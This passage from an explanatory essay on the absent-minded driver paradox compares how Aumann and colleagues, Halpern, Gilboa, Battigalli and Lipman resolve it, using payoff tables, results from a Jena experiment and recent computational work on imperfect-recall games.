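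Piccione and Rubinstein had proved the same result in their original article, where they called the test the modified multiselves approach. They accept the mathematics but dispute the claim that no other way of reasoning at an exit is legitimate.

### When several strategies pass

An action-optimal strategy need not be the best plan. Aumann and colleagues give an example with three exits that the driver cannot tell apart. The first is worth 7, the second 0 and the third 22, and driving past all three is worth 2. The pseudonymous blogger dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, uses the example to criticize their answer. Three strategies pass the test:

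| Probability of exiting, q | Expected payoff before the trip | Expected payoff at an exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 23/30 | 6.31 | 6.37 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 7.14 |

With q = 1/2, the driver assigns probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 to being at the first, second and third exits. Leaving now is worth 4/7 × 7 + 1/7 × 22 = 50/7, or about 7.14, and driving on is worth the same. But calculated before the trip, the strategy's expected payoff is 6.5, half a point less than that of always leaving at the first exit. The strategy q = 23/30 also passes the test, because leaving and driving on are again worth the same, even though any small change to q, up or down, would raise the expected payoff calculated before the trip.

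The test changes only one action at a time, but improving on a poor strategy can require changes at several exits together. Aumann and colleagues therefore rely on the planning stage, where the driver can compare whole strategies and choose to exit immediately.

dadadarren finds this unconvincing and asks why a driver at an exit shouldn't prefer the strategy worth 50/7 to the one worth 7. The comparison is misleading, however, for the reason that Grove and Halpern's counting brings out: an average over arrivals counts the longest trips three times. A driver who uses q = 1/2 really does average 6.5 per trip.

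A second objection from dadadarren is harder to answer. The best plan always passes the test, and Aumann and colleagues always choose it, so the calculation at the exit never affects what the driver does. A driver who already has the best plan can use the calculation to confirm that he has no reason to change it, but one who set off without planning would be left with three strategies and no way to choose among them.

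Halpern's gt-consistency avoids this difficulty. A driver who compares whole strategies as if he were at the first exit finds that q = 1 is worth 7 and every other strategy is worth less, so only q = 1 is gt-consistent.

### Two agents in place of one driver

Gilboa objects to the tree itself in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997). He argues that a decision problem can and should be set up so that no path passes through an information set more than once, and that the paradox comes from breaking this rule. In the version of the problem that Rapsch later formalized, two agents are equally likely to be at the first exit, and each takes the other's behavior as given.

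If the other agent leaves with probability 1/3, an agent does equally well by leaving or driving on, so q = 1/3 is the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. An agent who has to act also gives probability 3/5 to being at the first exit, because he is called on half the time there and a third of the time at the second. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) say in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* that Gilboa's answer and that of Aumann and colleagues differ in form but agree in substance.

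But Gilboa's game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always drives on. If the agent who drives on is at the first exit, the trip ends at home for a payoff of 4. If the agent who leaves is at the first exit, it ends in the disastrous area for 0. The average is 2, well above the 4/3 from the driver's best plan. The driver cannot copy this because it requires a lasting difference between the person at one exit and the person at the other.

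Piccione and Rubinstein use this equilibrium to argue that Gilboa has changed the problem. They also find it hard to believe that anyone would think of himself as two selves, equally likely to go first, each taking the other's choice as fixed.

### Orders that a later self cannot receive

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, gives the player slightly more control. A player who reconsiders can change his present action and also what he would do at information sets that his original plan would never have led him to. At one of those sets he would know that he had left the plan, but at a set that the plan does lead to, he would notice nothing unusual and would carry on as planned. Battigalli calls a strategy constrained time consistent if no such change improves it.

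His example is a variant of the match-nature game in which stopping is worth 2, and matching chance's move is worth 5 if chance moved left and 6 if it moved right. The best plan is to stop after a left move, and to continue and choose right after a right move, for an average of 4. After a left move, the player is tempted to continue and choose left for 5. But at the second choice he will assume that he followed the plan, infer that chance moved right, and choose right, so he should stop at the first choice.

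Halpern reaches the same conclusion for a player who forgets that he has switched. Battigalli also writes that if the player can find a way to change his later beliefs, the modeler should include it explicitly, and that "the decision problem would be different". This is very close to Halpern's position, although Battigalli keeps the ordinary game tree.

Every best plan is constrained time consistent, but so are some poor ones. In Battigalli's example, the plan of continuing only after a left move and then choosing left meets the condition, though its average payoff is 3.5. The absent-minded driver has one information set, and every strategy leads him to it, so for him constrained time consistency is the same as action-optimality.

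Piccione and Rubinstein think the condition suits a team whose members have trouble communicating. They object that a forgetful individual may still be able to pass on an order, as in their example of the officer and the artillery.

### The driver who expects to follow his new strategy

Piccione and Rubinstein credit Lipman with describing an approach that does not lead to 1/3. In this approach, the driver assumes that he will follow whatever strategy he picks at an exit both there and at any later exit. What he did at an earlier exit is already settled and affects the calculation only through α.

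For a fixed α, his best choice is q = (3 − α)/(6α). If he has been following q all along, then α = 1/(2 − q). Substituting this into the first formula gives

q = (5 − 3q)/6,

so 9q = 5 and q = 5/9. The matching α is 9/13.

Piccione and Rubinstein correctly describe this strategy as "exiting with probability 5/9" when they classify the symposium papers. A few pages later, in the thought experiment with the computer program, they mistakenly describe it as continuing with probability 5/9, when the probability of continuing is 4/9.

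| Approach | Is there a planning stage? | What the driver can change at an exit | What he believes there | Resulting q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern's gt-consistency | Yes | His whole strategy from the first exit onward | He reviews the plan as if α = 1 | 1/3 |
| Aumann, Hart and Perry | Yes | His present action | α = 3/5 | 1/3 |
| Battigalli | Yes | His present action, and his actions at information sets the plan never reaches (he has none) | α = 3/5 | 1/3 |
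| Gilboa | No | One agent's own probability of leaving | α = 3/5, with the other agent's behavior fixed | 1/3, if both agents act alike |
| Lipman | Not needed for the result | His strategy here and at any later exit | α = 9/13 | 5/9 |

### Why so many approaches arrive at 1/3

Four of the five approaches recommend q = 1/3, but not independently, because Aumann and colleagues, Battigalli and Gilboa all solve 2 − 6q = 0, the condition for the best plan the driver can make in the bar. That equation, for two exits, has a single solution, but with three exits several strategies can satisfy the corresponding condition, and gt-consistency and action-optimality no longer select the same ones.

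Whether the best plan is always action-optimal also depends on how the information sets are drawn. Normally each node belongs to exactly one set. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops that requirement and constructs a case in which the best plan is not action-optimal.

Agreement on 1/3 is a reason to keep to the plan, but it does not settle what was wrong with the argument for 2/3. Aumann and colleagues say the argument depends on the driver having control he lacks. Gilboa attributes the error to a badly drawn game tree. Halpern says the answer depends on when the driver reviews his plan and what he remembers about it afterward.

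The difference is plainer when the driver cannot randomize. As in the original puzzle, a driver who plans always to continue does better to leave now. One who plans always to exit must be at the first exit, where driving on and leaving at the next exit would be worth 4 instead of 0. So neither of his two strategies is action-optimal, which is the test Aumann and colleagues use. Gilboa's agents have only the unequal equilibrium, which the driver cannot use. Under gt-consistency, by contrast, "always continue" passes, and the driver ends up at the motel as he planned.

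Aumann and colleagues thought the case without dice was not particularly interesting and supposed that Piccione and Rubinstein would agree, but Piccione and Rubinstein disagree. Halpern has the more complete answer to this case, though it requires the driver to review his plan as if he were at the first exit.

### Piccione and Rubinstein's reply

Piccione and Rubinstein grant that the assumptions of Aumann and colleagues are possible and even plausible, but they see no compelling reason to treat them as the only way to understand the problem. Aumann and colleagues had called the idea of changing one's behavior at another exit a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein answer that it would be just as mysterious for the driver to treat a change of mind as a single event with no bearing on what he will do when he faces the same circumstances again.

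Aumann and colleagues also complained that nobody had produced an explicit scenario in which the paradox occurs. Piccione and Rubinstein compare this to demanding a real example of the barber in a logical puzzle who shaves exactly those men who don't shave themselves. If every scenario must be built from consistent assumptions, they say, then by definition none will contain a paradox. But people usually conclude that the barber cannot exist, and Aumann and colleagues say something similar about the driver's inconsistency.

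Piccione and Rubinstein's general complaint is that each author removes the puzzle by settling on one reading. This fits most of the symposium papers, which choose a rule for what the driver can change and apply it within the existing theory. It fits Halpern's approach less well, because he uses local states to represent different readings as different models instead of selecting one. Piccione and Rubinstein agree with Lipman that there is no "one true way" to model how a forgetful person sees his situation.

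### What people do at the exits

Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, tested whether people exit more readily on the road than they had planned to. They recruited 144 students in Jena, Germany, and showed them highway maps with different payoffs. For each map, a student filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew one ball at each exit. This let the students randomize in the same way when planning and when on the road.

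In the planning stage, the students chose one urn per map, and that choice applied to both exits. In the second stage, each map appeared twice, scattered among 144 decisions, and each choice applied to only one exit. The maps came in several colors to make them harder to remember. For half the students, the first appearance always stood for the first exit. For the other half, the computer decided at random which choice applied to which exit, so even students with perfect memory could not know which exit they were at. Half of each group also had to guess the exit and bet on their guess.

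Ten of the payoff combinations had the driver's structure. The students chose a higher probability of exiting in the second stage for all ten, in all four groups, and 37 of the 40 differences were significant at the 10 percent level. Two of the maps are especially informative:

| Group | Payoffs 0, 40, 10: planned q | On the road | Payoffs 20, 50, 30: planned q | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
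| Natural order, with guesses | 22% | 56% | 37% | 58% |
| Natural order, no guesses | 23% | 47% | 36% | 50% |
| Random order, with guesses | 26% | 31% | 39% | 44% |
| Random order, no guesses | 20% | 24% | 36% | 42% |
| Best plan | 33% | | 25% | |

The first map is the driver's own problem with the payoffs multiplied by ten. The students planned to exit less often than they should have. If they expected to follow those plans at the other exit, they had good reason to exit at the one they had reached, even by Aumann and colleagues' standard of action-optimality, so the increase in exits is not evidence against it. The second map is a better test because the students planned to exit too often. By action-optimality they should then have driven on, but they exited even more often than they had planned.

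Levati and colleagues conclude that the results support Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis, but some of the behavior fits neither side. In the random-order group, students' guesses about which exit they were at were no better than chance, yet those who guessed the second exit were more likely to leave. Levati and colleagues suggest that people sometimes act as if they knew where they were. The experiment doesn't show that people are right to depart from their plans, only that they do so.

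They also report an earlier experiment by Huck and Müller, who followed Gilboa in replacing the driver with two people. With repeated play, the pairs learned to use the unequal equilibrium, in which one leaves and the other drives on.

### The solutions that later researchers use

Lambert and colleagues extend the idea of controlling one action at a time to games with several players. In their example, a policeman chasing an absentminded driver can wait at the first exit or at the end of the highway, while a camera guards the second exit. The driver gets 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise. This game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one player could gain by changing his whole strategy. Whatever the policeman does, the driver would do better by always exiting or always continuing than by choosing at random at each exit, and the policeman would then want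 to wait where the driver is going.

Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can change only their present action. In one such equilibrium of the chase, the driver leaves with probability about 0.38 and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability about 0.45. The driver then escapes 38 percent of the time, but would escape 55 percent of the time by always leaving at the first exit. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions are reasonable only if one accepts that players control just their present action.

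*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a computational study by Tewolde and coauthors, names the rival ideas after causal and evidential decision theory and compares both with Nash equilibrium. Under the causal version, a player considers departing from his strategy only once, as Aumann and colleagues propose. Under the evidential version, he assumes that any change he makes at an information set applies every time he reaches it. In the three-exit example, all three strategies pass the causal test, but only exiting at once passes the evidential one.

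Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, adopt the causal version, but for a practical reason. They call finding the best plan in advance the most natural objective, but this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A leading commercial program failed on all but tiny examples. Strategies that pass the causal test are much easier to find. On 61 test problems, the quickest way to find them was regret matching, a method that shifts probability toward actions that would have done better in earlier rounds of the calculation.
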